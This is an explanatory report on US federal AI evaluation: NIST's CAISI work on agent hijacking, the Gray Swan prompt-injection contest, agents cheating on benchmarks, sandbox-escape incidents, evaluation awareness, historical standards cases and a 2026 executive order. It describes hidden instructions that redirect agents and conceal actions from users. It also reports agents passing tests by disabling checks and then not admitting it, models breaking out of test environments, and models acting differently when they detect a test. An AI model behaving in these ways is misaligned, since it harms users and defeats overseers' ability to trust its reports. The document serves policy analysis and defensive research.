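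What the British institute has published indicates that the center doesn't depend entirely on companies. Its dependence also varies with the work. It can download open-weight models, and it can buy access to a released American model like any other customer. It needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release or without its filters. Unfortunately, the agreements are most useful for those tests.

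Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that companies benefit too, partly because government testers have access to intelligence that companies lack. OpenAI said its work with NIST yielded insights into two new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. In June 2026, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the center, according to Gizmodo. A company that finds the testing valuable is less likely to quit over one bad result, though it might also prefer a tester that cannot order fixes.

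The British institute is a better example for the supporters. It can't force companies to cooperate either, but it publishes results on American models, and the companies still give it access. So voluntary access alone doesn't explain why the American center has published so little about those models. The White House's instructions seem at least as important.

Voluntary access still has a serious weakness, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to participate. In July 2026, Transformer described a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require frontier developers to hire a licensed outside auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would also authorize $100 million for the center and have it oversee the auditors.

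## How do outside researchers help NIST test AI agents?

Outside researchers help mostly by attacking the agents. In a competition whose results came out in March 2026, 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 AI models, and they succeeded against every model. The NIST center advised on the competition and received the data. Outside researchers also build many of the public tests that the center runs, and they can comment on its draft guidance. Their tests have clearly changed how the center works, but the effect of their comments is less clear.

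### How agent hijacking works

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a pancake recipe online and order the ingredients. One recipe page has an instruction in tiny print for AI agents to add 12 lemons to the order. The agent complies, and the user finds out when the groceries arrive. This is a harmless example of agent hijacking, the same kind of attack as the fraudulent invoice that fooled the bank's assistant.

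CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments that the center first published in January 2025. The center used AgentDojo, a free set of test scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In each scenario, an agent gets an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat system and comes across data that contains an attack.

The agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting hijacking at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from the center and red teamers from the British institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and tested them on another, so an attack couldn't do well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also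 worked in the other three settings.

The 11% figure measured only how well the model resisted old attacks. A company that relied on it would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new attacks, and a small federal office can't write them all itself.

The center's staff also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious tasks, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted site. They released the improved version for anyone to use.

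### The Gray Swan competition

A competition can produce far more attacks than government staff can in a few days. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan hosted it and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the idea, and the British institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition. CAISI had a smaller part, giving feedback on the scoring, the scenarios and the paper, and three of its staff are co-authors. It says it also contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own security tests.

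The agent used tools such as shopping or health services in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in eight. The participant, acting as the attacker, controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read.

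A successful attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Gray Swan required concealment because users often read only the final reply. If the shopping agent had mentioned that it was adding 12 lemons because a web page said so, the user could have canceled them.

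After removing duplicates, Gray Swan counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, but they beat Opus in only 13. (The other four scenarios were a trial round.)

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a well-known science test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a company's training methods matter more than its models' general ability, which is plausible, though 13 models are too few to settle it.

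The success rates are hard to apply to real life. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan had also asked companies to turn off the extra filters that some of them use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent.

However, the requirement that attacks stay hidden lowered the official success rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. About half of these harmful actions were counted as failed attacks only because Gemini's reply revealed them, though an honest reply is little help to a user whose files are already deleted.

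The ranking of the models is more reliable because participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. This also makes it less concerning that Anthropic proposed the contest and its models ranked highest. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mainly reflect their skills.

### Do attacks carry over between models?

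After the contest, Gray Swan took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten a weak model rarely worked on stronger ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5.

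One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The attacks presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Models from different companies share some weaknesses, so a bank could reduce its risk by choosing a stronger model but could not eliminate it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. The shopping agent, for example, could ask the user to approve anything that isn't in the recipe.

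Many attacks that had succeeded in the contest failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model. The contest had scored each attack on a single try, so luck probably affected many individual results.

Outsiders can download the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any proprietary model. Gray Swan shared the full data with the British and American institutes, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Withholding the rest from the public is sensible, since some of the attacks may still work, but it means outsiders can't check most of the 8,648 successes.

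The models in the paper are now about a year old, and newer ones may be harder to hijack. Of the repeated attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued the contests with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds through August 2026 and names the US center as a partner. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

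### What a low success rate means for a persistent attacker

As with the 2023 chatbot contest, a low success rate per attempt can hide a high chance of eventual success. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 2% success rate and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and 50 emails cost almost nothing to send.

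The formula fails if the result of one attempt helps predict the result of the next. Suppose an attack always works on one agent in 50 and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but trying it 50 times on a randomly chosen agent still gives only a 2% chance of success. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each failure will improve.

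In the center's own tests, the formula's prediction was too high. Staff gave hijacked agents five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

The likely reason is that some tasks were much harder than others. If four attacks worked 71% of the time and the fifth never worked, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. The real success rates were presumably not split so cleanly, but CAISI found that they varied widely. For example, agents often ran a malicious program, but the file theft had a low success rate.

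Opus 4.5's results in the competition are similar. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten it in about 80% of the scenarios, but they beat it in only 35%. Uneven effort across scenarios probably explains part of the gap, but Opus also seems to have been nearly immune in some scenarios and noticeably weaker in others. A company choosing an agent for a particular job should therefore look for results on similar jobs as well as the average.

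### Why agents cheat on tests, and what it does to scores

Test results can also be wrong without any attacker, because agents sometimes cheat. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive. An agent might find the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

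The center used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests, and people then checked each case of successful cheating.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer code that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair, for example by turning off a check | 0.2% |
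| CVE-Bench, the center's private version (attacks using known flaws) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums, since the tool may have missed some cases. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle.

Cheating raises a model's score without showing that it has the skill being tested. On most of these tests the effect was small, but it varied between models. OpenAI's o4-mini was the only model that passed the software tests without a proper repair. It did so on five of the 498 tasks, which added one percentage point to its score, so a gap of that size between two models could come entirely from cheating. On CVE-Bench, cheating could make a model look better at exploiting specific flaws than it is, although knocking a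 server offline can also do harm.

Outside researchers helped the center find and fix these problems. Users of SWE-bench Verified had reported that agents could read later versions of the code in a project's history, so the center searched its own records for cases of this. It found that one model had looked at later changes, but not at the official answer to its problem. CVE-Bench's developers released a version that closed several loopholes, and the center began to adopt it.

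CAISI has also changed its own procedures. Under the new rules in its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests run offline, and hacking tests allow agents to install software and visit approved websites. The CVE-Bench instructions now require an agent to use the flaw it has been given, and crashing the target in some other way counts as a failure. Programmers look things up online, so an offline coding test may underestimate what an agent could do at work.

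Newer models still cheat. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that the British institute had found cheating attempts by every model it had tested for this, including GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so evaluators have to check what an agent did rather than rely on its account. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating on ordinary tasks and recorded it in 8% of runs by Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which was tested in November.

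### What to do when an agent breaks out of a test

Breaking the rules of a test is more serious when an agent affects systems outside the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That October, federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices that address such control incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models.

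NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In a control incident, the agent acts without instructions from anyone, as when a shopping agent breaks into a shop's computer to get a lower price. Agent hijacking doesn't count because the agent is following someone's instructions, such as a hidden line on a web page that makes it order lemons.

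The guidance recommends that organizations give an agent only the access it needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assume it will find any mistakes in their security. They should also be able to stop it quickly. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, contact anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Some of the advice is for organizations to work with independent auditors and evaluators and to give affected third parties a way to report incidents. Organizations should also record near misses, in which an agent almost caused an incident. Near misses could be especially useful to outside researchers if companies disclosed them, because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt.

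### Other ways to contribute

Researchers can also write to NIST. In January 2026, NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents in a request for information that cited the center's research on hijacking (Federal Register, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, sent a reply that is listed in its *All Governance Papers*. It recommended more work on "evaluation awareness," in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could get a misleadingly good score. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of CNAS, a Washington think tank, also replied with *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*.

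NIST requests comments on its draft documents as well. Four drafts from 2026 bear on AI testing.

| Draft | Subject | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models and agents | March 31, 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | How organizations can build their own tests | October 6, 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Types of attack on AI, and defenses | December 18, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | February 22, 2027 |

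AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's goals, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from ANSI, the nonprofit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The new edition of SP 2400-102 focuses on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026).

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the uplift draft on November 24. The draft could benefit especially from comments by people who have run uplift studies, because small design choices can change the result. For example, a model will seem to help more if the people working without it can't use a search engine either.

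Organizations that want a longer-term role can work with NIST through its consortium. NIST says the consortium will focus on AI innovation and adoption and have six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The consortium probably suits companies and universities better than independent hackers, who would have to give up paid work to attend meetings.

In July 2026 NIST also announced AI Technology Evaluation, a program that will grade models in selected areas using data that isn't available elsewhere (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Private data makes cheating harder, but outsiders can't check the questions, just as they can't with the center's own private tests.

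### Do comments change the documents?

Public comments sometimes change NIST's guidance, by NIST's own account. In July 2024 the center released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. The second draft, in January 2025, added appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks, and covered open models in more detail. The center presented these changes as a response to public comments, which is fairly good evidence that comments can widen a document's scope. But staff may have planned some of the changes anyway, so this doesn't show how much influence any one commenter had.

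There is less evidence for the documents on AI agents, partly because two of the four drafts are still open for comment. Outsiders can also influence a document before NIST drafts it. For example, NIST based AI 800-4, its report on monitoring AI after release, partly on workshops with practitioners.

The May 2026 workshop on AI incidents may have had a similar effect. The workshop's findings, which NIST published on November 2, include that model developers need resources to help them prepare for incidents. The October guidance is such a resource, but the Hugging Face break-in had also given the agencies an obvious reason to write it. The workshop's influence should be easier to judge in the planned update to NIST's general incident response guidelines, because readers will be able to compare the update with the current version and with the workshop's findings.

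## What has made federal evaluations of other technologies credible?

Federal evaluations have earned the most trust when outsiders could attack a technology themselves, or when a neutral agency tested it on hidden data and published the results by name. NIST has used both approaches, but it has also issued a standard that the NSA had shaped, played down warnings about the standard, and then had to withdraw it. NIST's newest program, the AI Technology Evaluation, resembles the successful cases in most ways, but its first three tests measure useful skills, such as reading scientific images, rather than dangerous ones.

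### The contest to replace the national cipher

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. From 1977 the federal standard cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks also used to protect PINs. According to the cryptographer Thomas Berson, IBM had offered the only candidate, and the NSA worked with IBM to change parts of it and shorten the key. Critics said the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine recovered a DES key in 56 hours.

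The government had meanwhile tried a secret design, the Clipper Chip, which it announced in 1993. The chip used a classified cipher called SKIPJACK and let officials with a court order recover the key. Since the public couldn't examine SKIPJACK, the government let five experts do so, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They seem to have been right, because SKIPJACK still looked strong for its key length when it became public in 1998. But the panel changed few minds, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021). In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later helped organize the Voting Village, found a flaw in the key recovery system around the cipher.

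Smid led NIST's search for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which began in January 1997. This time NIST asked outsiders to comment on the rules, and settled the key sizes at an open workshop. Cryptographers from 12 countries submitted 15 complete designs. NIST published them all so that anyone, including rival designers, could try to break them. NIST had no money to pay for this work, so the rewards were fame and publishable papers.

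An attack could disqualify a cipher without being practical. With a 128-bit key, an attacker should have to try up to 2^128 keys. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists an attack on the Australian candidate LOKI97 that needed about 2^56 blocks of text with their encrypted versions. That is about 72 quadrillion blocks, far too many to collect, but the attack showed that LOKI97 was weaker than its key length implied. Outsiders claimed major attacks on five of the 15 candidates, and NIST confirmed weaknesses in three of those. NIST dropped all five, which were also among the slowest candidates.

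NIST considered scoring the AES finalists numerically but found little agreement on how to weight the criteria, so it relied on judgment. Outsiders had much of the same evidence and could compare NIST's judgment with their own. At a 1999 conference in Rome, attendees filled in feedback sheets, and their five favorites were the five finalists NIST later picked. NIST posted 136 sets of comments on those finalists. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) gives the public's arguments for and against approving several ciphers and explains why NIST approved only one. Commenters could see how NIST had dealt with their arguments, which has been harder with its guidance on AI agents.

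In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgian cryptographers, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It would have been hard to argue that the NSA had planted a weakness in a foreign design that rival teams had spent two years trying to break. By 2020 more than 5,700 implementations of AES had passed federal checks, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

During the AES competition, NIST worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate cipher, which would force NIST to rate the cipher lower without saying why. Talks with the NSA produced no good solution, and Smid writes that the situation never arose. AES therefore doesn't show how an open evaluation can handle secret evidence, a problem that classified AI benchmarks also raise.

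### The standard NIST had to withdraw

Ciphers need keys that nobody can guess, so software has to generate random numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four ways to do this, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had supplied.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it, and for large numbers nobody knows a practical way to reverse this. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ, and takes its next secret number from sP.

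Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. Other people can't work out d from P and Q, so they can't tell whether anyone knows d.

By NIST's own account, cryptographers identified the potential weakness while the standard was still in development. The response was to let users generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the default ones. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the problem at a cryptography conference. (Ferguson had helped design Twofish, one of the AES finalists.) The security company RSA still kept Dual_EC as the default in a software library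 that, according to Threatpost, many commercial products used. SecurityWeek (2014) reported that RSA's chief, Art Coviello, later said keeping that default allowed the company to meet government requirements.

In September 2013 news organizations published documents from Edward Snowden. The documents said the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). That month NIST (2013) told people to stop using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for comment. It removed Dual_EC from the draft in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm," and made the removal final in 2015.

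The harm may have gone beyond what the NSA intended. In December 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed finding unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers determined that someone had replaced Q with a different point. Whoever chose that point could probably have decrypted customers' traffic.

NIST had run the AES contest only a few years before Dual_EC, so NIST's name alone doesn't make a document trustworthy. Dual_EC had a published method and a public comment process, as AES did. In a 2015 conference talk, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey explained what went wrong. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and the editing committee had "ignored or minimized feedback from outside" (Kelsey (2015)). NIST has since published principles for developing cryptographic standards and set up a board to review older ones. The board began with AES, which Mouha and Dworkin (2021) reviewed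 in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*.

### Hidden photos and named vendors

NIST has tested companies' face recognition software since 2000, and continuously since 2017. A developer sends NIST a working program without its source code. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photos that developers never see, such as police mugshots and pictures from visa applications. Developers from any country can enter for free. NIST publishes the test plans and each program's error rates under its developer's name.

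Because NIST repeats the tests, the results show how much programs have improved as well as how they rank. In 2018 it reported that the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared error rates across groups of people for 189 programs. When judging whether two photos showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some had much smaller gaps.

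Opponents of face recognition cited the large gaps, and industry groups cited the programs with small ones. They disagreed about policy but mostly accepted the measurements. An airport could also use the results to choose a better program, which it couldn't have done if NIST had published only an average for the industry.

The tests are voluntary, however, and Amazon, which had sold face recognition to police, did not submit its software for the 2019 report. The tests also measure software, not how people use it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit after a face recognition search wrongly matched him to an image from a store's security video. A program's error rate on visa photos is a poor guide to how it will perform on a low-quality image, or to whether detectives will check the result.

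### Advice that Congress stopped funding

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch or from companies. OTA evaluated technologies mostly by weighing other people's evidence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff consulted panels of people with competing interests, sent drafts to outside reviewers and published about 750 reports.

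Some of OTA's reports influenced policy. In 1983 OTA found little evidence that lie detector tests worked for screening employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them. In 1984 Ash Carter, who later launched Hack the Pentagon as defense secretary, studied President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defense in space. Carter had access to classified information but wrote an unclassified paper for OTA. He concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it.

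A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports often arrived too late to be useful, duplicated other agencies' work and favored Democrats. The complaint about speed had some merit, since a major study could take two years. The charge of bias is harder to support, because neither party had a majority on OTA's board. OTA was independent of the companies and agencies whose technologies it studied, but it had no protection from Congress, which funded it. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of OTA's work.

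### Six tests of a credible evaluation

These cases support six tests that outsiders can apply to an evaluation of AI.

| Test | AES | Face recognition | OTA | Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the maker | Yes; rivals attacked each design | Yes | Yes | No; the NSA supplied the algorithm and helped write the standard |
| Adequate access | Full designs and code | Working programs | Varied by study | Full algorithm, but not how the NSA chose P and Q |
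| Published method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Named results | Yes | Yes | Seldom relevant | Not a comparison |
| Hidden test data | Not needed | Yes | Not used | Not used |
| A way for outsiders to object | Comments, with reasons for the decision | Limited, because outsiders can't see the photos | Outside review of drafts | Comments, but NIST played them down |

An evaluation doesn't always need all six. Hidden data is important when a developer could train a product on the test. A face recognition company could train on the test photos, but a cipher can't be trained on the attacks used to test it. Independence matters more when the data is secret, because outsiders can't repeat the test. Publishing the method lets them check everything except the data, so they have to take less on trust.

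Dual_EC shows that access can look complete and still be inadequate. Anyone could read the algorithm, but its safety depended on how the NSA had chosen two points. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith," and NIST's own history is a good reason to agree.

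### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is closest in design to the face recognition tests. A testing division runs it, not the NIST center. Under the road map NIST (2026) published on July 24, outside organizations supply datasets that nobody else can get, each with a task for models to perform. Anyone who accepts the rules can enter a model, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

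NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests. The scores below are for an example model, and lower is better on all three.

| Test | What the model has to judge | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether an image shows one dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
| Human genome | Whether all the genetic variants listed for an image are correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
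| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (detection cost) |

None of these tests measures whether a model is dangerous or easy to attack, although Kelley described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis." A laboratory could learn from a good score that a model might help with its images, but a bank could not learn whether the same model would obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

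The published method lets outsiders interpret the scores. For instance, the example model's error rate on the genome test averaged 56% across the two kinds of error. Random guessing would average about 50%, so the model seems to have done slightly worse than chance.

The public safety score needs more work. NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of scenes show an emergency and that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed emergency. The resulting formula is

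score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate.

A system that never raised an alarm would score 1. One that caught every emergency but raised a false alarm in one quiet scene out of 1,000 would score 1.98, which is worse. This weighting might suit a dispatcher with hundreds of quiet cameras, or someone may have swapped the two costs by mistake. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66, so the example model's 0.07 implies it raised none, unless NIST calculated the posted score differently. Outsiders can raise these questions because NIST published the formula. They can't inspect the footage, but they can read in the test description that it comes from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. A model that does well on this footage may do worse with real emergencies.

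AITE's publication rules are stricter than the NIST center's practice with American models. NIST says it will post results for every submitted system and name the organization that submitted it, so a company shouldn't be able to keep a bad score private. But in mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* had scores only for "Example Model 1," an open-source model from fall 2025, so it showed how the scoring works but didn't help anyone choose a model.

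The program handles objections less well. The road map gives an email address for questions but no procedure for disputing a score or a label. If a data provider labeled an image wrongly, a model could lose points for a correct answer without its developer seeing why. The road map also doesn't rule out a company both supplying a dataset and entering a model, which could let the company test its model on data it chose, though the separate participation agreement may address this. NIST's *FAQs* rightly warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

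PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* set the launch in the context of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, but NIST had written the public safety test by late May, before the break-in. Hidden test data also wouldn't stop an agent from escaping, because it protects the score, not the computer network.

### Where AI is harder to evaluate

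The AES contest took almost five years, and NIST allowed no changes to the designs during the first round. AI developers release new models every few weeks and can change a hosted model without renaming it. The face recognition tests are a better guide for evaluating these models, because NIST accepts new programs continuously and reports a separate result for each version. AITE can do the same with its online scores. Its summary reports, which NIST promises at least once a year, will mostly describe models that their developers have already replaced.

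Access is also harder to arrange. Face recognition companies hand NIST a program that it can run on its own computers, but the leading AI companies usually keep their models on their own servers. NIST would have to either persuade them to hand over a copy or send them the hidden questions. If it did the latter, a company could store the questions and train its next model on the answers. A contract could forbid this, but outsiders would have no way to check.

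A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, and it could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Other technologies have done this only when engineers planned it. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the excess pollution by measuring it on ordinary roads.

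Hidden data doesn't solve this problem, because an unfamiliar question can still look like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at it. This ability matters most for tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, and less for counting quantum dots, where a model has little obvious reason to act differently. As in the Volkswagen case, evaluators can compare the results of behavior tests with what the model does in ordinary use.

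Finally, publishing a test can do harm. Attacks on AES candidates endangered almost nobody because the ciphers were not yet protecting anyone's data. But an attacker could use the answers to a chemical weapons test, and a high score would show which model to ask. The government still needs such tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging models' risk in chemistry, through a partnership with the NIST center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

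An agency that keeps such questions private, as the center did with its biology test of GLM-5.2, could let outside experts see them and report on whether the test is sound. Carter's missile defense paper is an encouraging precedent, but the SKIPJACK panel is a discouraging one, since its five experts were probably right and still convinced few people. Skeptics couldn't check the panel's work until the cipher became public five years later. Agencies could likewise wait to publish questions that use software flaws until most users have installed the patches. Instructions for making a nerve agent will be just as dangerous in five years, so for tests involving such instructions, the public may never get more than the method, the scores and the judgment of people who have seen the questions.

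## Why are the newest federal AI tests secret, and who can check them?

Executive Order 14409 makes the tests secret by directing agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The order doesn't classify the rules for reviewing models before release, but the White House has refused to publish them. Agencies have good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but the reasons for hiding the rules are much weaker. As far as the public knows, nobody outside the government has checked the tests, and the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

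### What section 3 of the order sets up

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a test and work with AI developers to design a voluntary process for using it. The agencies had to consult White House officials and NIST.

The text in the Federal Register begins with a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities." The agencies also have to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

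The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST helps design the benchmark but is not listed among those consulted. The wording is a little ambiguous, because "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as covering both.

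The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate," but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't define "researchers" or specify who decides what is appropriate.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners." Under the order, this period ends when those partners are due to get the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to several power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15, the government's access could begin on September 1, 75 days before public release.

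The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Early access is meant to let organizations such as banks and power companies find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model.

Section 3 says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part and still release its model, but it can't refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a comment quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model that a company kept on its own servers, but once the model was on sale, the agency could test it without the developer's help.

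The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order also provides no new money for the tests.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign a version of the order in May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft. Its section 3 is almost identical to the final one, with the same classified benchmark, NSA role and bar on licensing. The main difference is that the draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access.

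The review was already voluntary in the draft, though The Next Web describes a change from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one.

Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Some reports gave a simpler reason, that the leading chief executives couldn't attend the signing. After Trump signed the final version, Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

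Thirty days is probably enough to run a set of prepared tests. The NIST center finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. But 30 days would be very little time for an uplift study, which needs human participants, or for investigating an unexpected result.

### How voluntary is the review?

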